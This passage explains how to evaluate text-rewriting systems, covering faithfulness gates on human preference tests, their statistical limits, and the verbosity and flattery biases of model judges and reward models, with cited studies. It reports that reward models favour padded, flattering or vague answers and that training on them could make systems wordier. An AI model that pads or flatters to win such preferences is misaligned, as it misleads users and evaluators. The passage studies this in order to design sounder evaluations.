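In a hypothetical test, raters compare an expansive system with a plainer one on 200 pairs of outputs, with no ties. They prefer the expansive system in 120 pairs (60%). Other people, who don't know the votes, check every output against its source. They find that the expansive system fails to preserve the source's meaning in 50 pairs, and the plainer system in 10 other pairs.

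| Pairs | Number | Expansive system won | Rival won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive system changed the meaning | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Rival changed the meaning | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both kept the meaning | 140 | 79 | 61 |
| All pairs | 200 | 120 | 80 |

Under the gate, an unfaithful output can't beat a faithful one. The expansive system therefore loses the 35 wins it gained with unfaithful rewrites and gains the 4 that its rival won in the same way:

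120 − 35 + 4 = 89

The gate lowers the expansive system's win rate from 60% to 44.5%, which puts its rival ahead. But with 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test is too small to establish that the rival is better.

Evaluations are often too small to reliably detect differences between systems, and adding a faithfulness gate doesn't fix that. Liu and colleagues found that 100 articles gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between two summarization systems, and that 500 gave about 50%.

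The expansive system won 79 (56%) of the 140 pairs in which both systems kept the meaning, so raters liked its writing even when it was faithful. It won 70% of the 50 pairs in which it had changed the meaning. The higher rate would fit the critics' argument that raters reward embellishment, but with so few pairs the difference could be chance.

An evaluator shouldn't use the 56% as the main result, because excluding the unfaithful pairs means the expansive system isn't penalized for failing five times as often as the other system. The figure is still useful to a developer, because it suggests that the expansive system could keep much of its appeal if it stopped changing the meaning.

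The rules must also cover pairs in which both outputs fail. Recording these pairs as ties would hide that neither output was acceptable, so it would be clearer to count them separately as joint failures.

### When a gate is too strict

A simple gate treats every failure alike, so the result can depend on how strictly people define failure. Suppose 14 of the expansive system's 35 reversed wins involved trivial changes, such as "dropped" for "dipped". If the evaluator restores those wins, the system has 103 of 200, or 51.5%, and leads again. Restoring only 11 would tie the two systems.

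One solution is to apply the gate only to major errors and report minor ones separately. The evaluator needs to set the boundary between major and minor errors before seeing the votes, because otherwise they could easily choose one that produces the winner they prefer. Two people should also check each output, with a third to settle disagreements, because a single mistaken label can reverse a result.

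The gate would fail long summaries more often than short ones, even if the system is equally reliable per claim. If a system gets each claim right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a summary with five claims has a 95% chance of containing no error, while one with 20 claims has an 82% chance. For long texts, an evaluator could set a maximum error rate per claim but still fail any output with a serious mistake, such as a wrong dose.

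A gate may also favour systems that hardly change anything, since a system that returns the source word for word preserves its meaning without doing the rewriting. When Thillainathan and colleagues trained a version of AuthorMix on a meaning score alone, its output became a near-copy of the source and barely moved towards the target style. The evaluator can prevent this by also requiring an output to do what the user asked, such as shortening the text or making it livelier.

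The strictness of the faithfulness check should depend on the request. Even a small change in the strength of a claim might count as a failure in a patient leaflet, but it could be acceptable when the user asks for a "punchier" sentence.

### Using model judges

Checking every output by hand is expensive, so evaluators often use model judges. This doesn't remove the problem, because models can have the same biases as people or stronger ones.

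*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023) defines a model judge's verbosity bias as how often it disagrees with people who chose the shorter answer minus how often it disagrees with people who chose the longer one. If a judge disagreed with people in 40% of the first group and 15% of the second, the difference of 25 percentage points would show that it leans towards longer answers more than people do.

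That measure treats people's choices as correct. A model judge that copied those choices perfectly would have no verbosity bias by this standard, even if people overvalued length. The measure can therefore show whether the judge is a good substitute for raters, but not whether the judge or the raters reward faithfulness.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers made pairs of answers in which one answer exaggerated one of these features. Models preferred the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time, and their preferences differed from people's about 40% of the time. The features' average correlation was 0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

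This is some of the better evidence against the idea that people reward any kind of padding. It also means that training a system with a reward model could make it wordier than people want. But vividness isn't one of the five features, and the comparison doesn't test whether people notice when the meaning has changed.

Model judges also differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured padded answers, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, while a fourth was slightly biased against them, at −0.12. An evaluator therefore needs to test each judge separately, because not every judge is biased towards length and the same correction won't suit them all.

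A judge model with little verbosity bias may still be unable to check meaning. Liu and colleagues had a March 2023 version of GPT-4 score news summaries, then compared its scores with people's checks of individual facts. For individual summaries, the rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.47 for a simple program that counts the words a summary shares with the reference. These figures don't show that current models, which are much stronger, would fail, but they are a reason to test a judge.

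A model judge's instructions matter as much as a human rater's. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare A3S with TinyStyler, and it preferred A3S in 71% of comparisons on the same kind of text, excluding ties, against 62% for people. They instructed GPT-4.1 to judge only writing style and showed it a sample by the target author but not the source, so it couldn't have penalised A3S for dropping Mourinho.

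Planted pairs also work well for testing model judges, because they don't use people's preferences as the standard. The evaluator can measure how often a judge catches a known change in degree, certainty or cause, and whether it misses more of them when the wording is expansive. Asking the judge to list each claim that the source doesn't support should also work better than asking it to pick an overall winner, though the evaluator would need to confirm that with planted pairs.

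Even a fairly good judge can reduce the work while a person makes the final decision. Suppose it flags 80 of 400 outputs. A person checks all 80, plus a random 40 of the 320 it didn't flag, and finds changed meanings in two of those 40. The evaluator can then roughly estimate that the judge missed 16 changes among the 320, and the person has read 120 outputs instead of 400.
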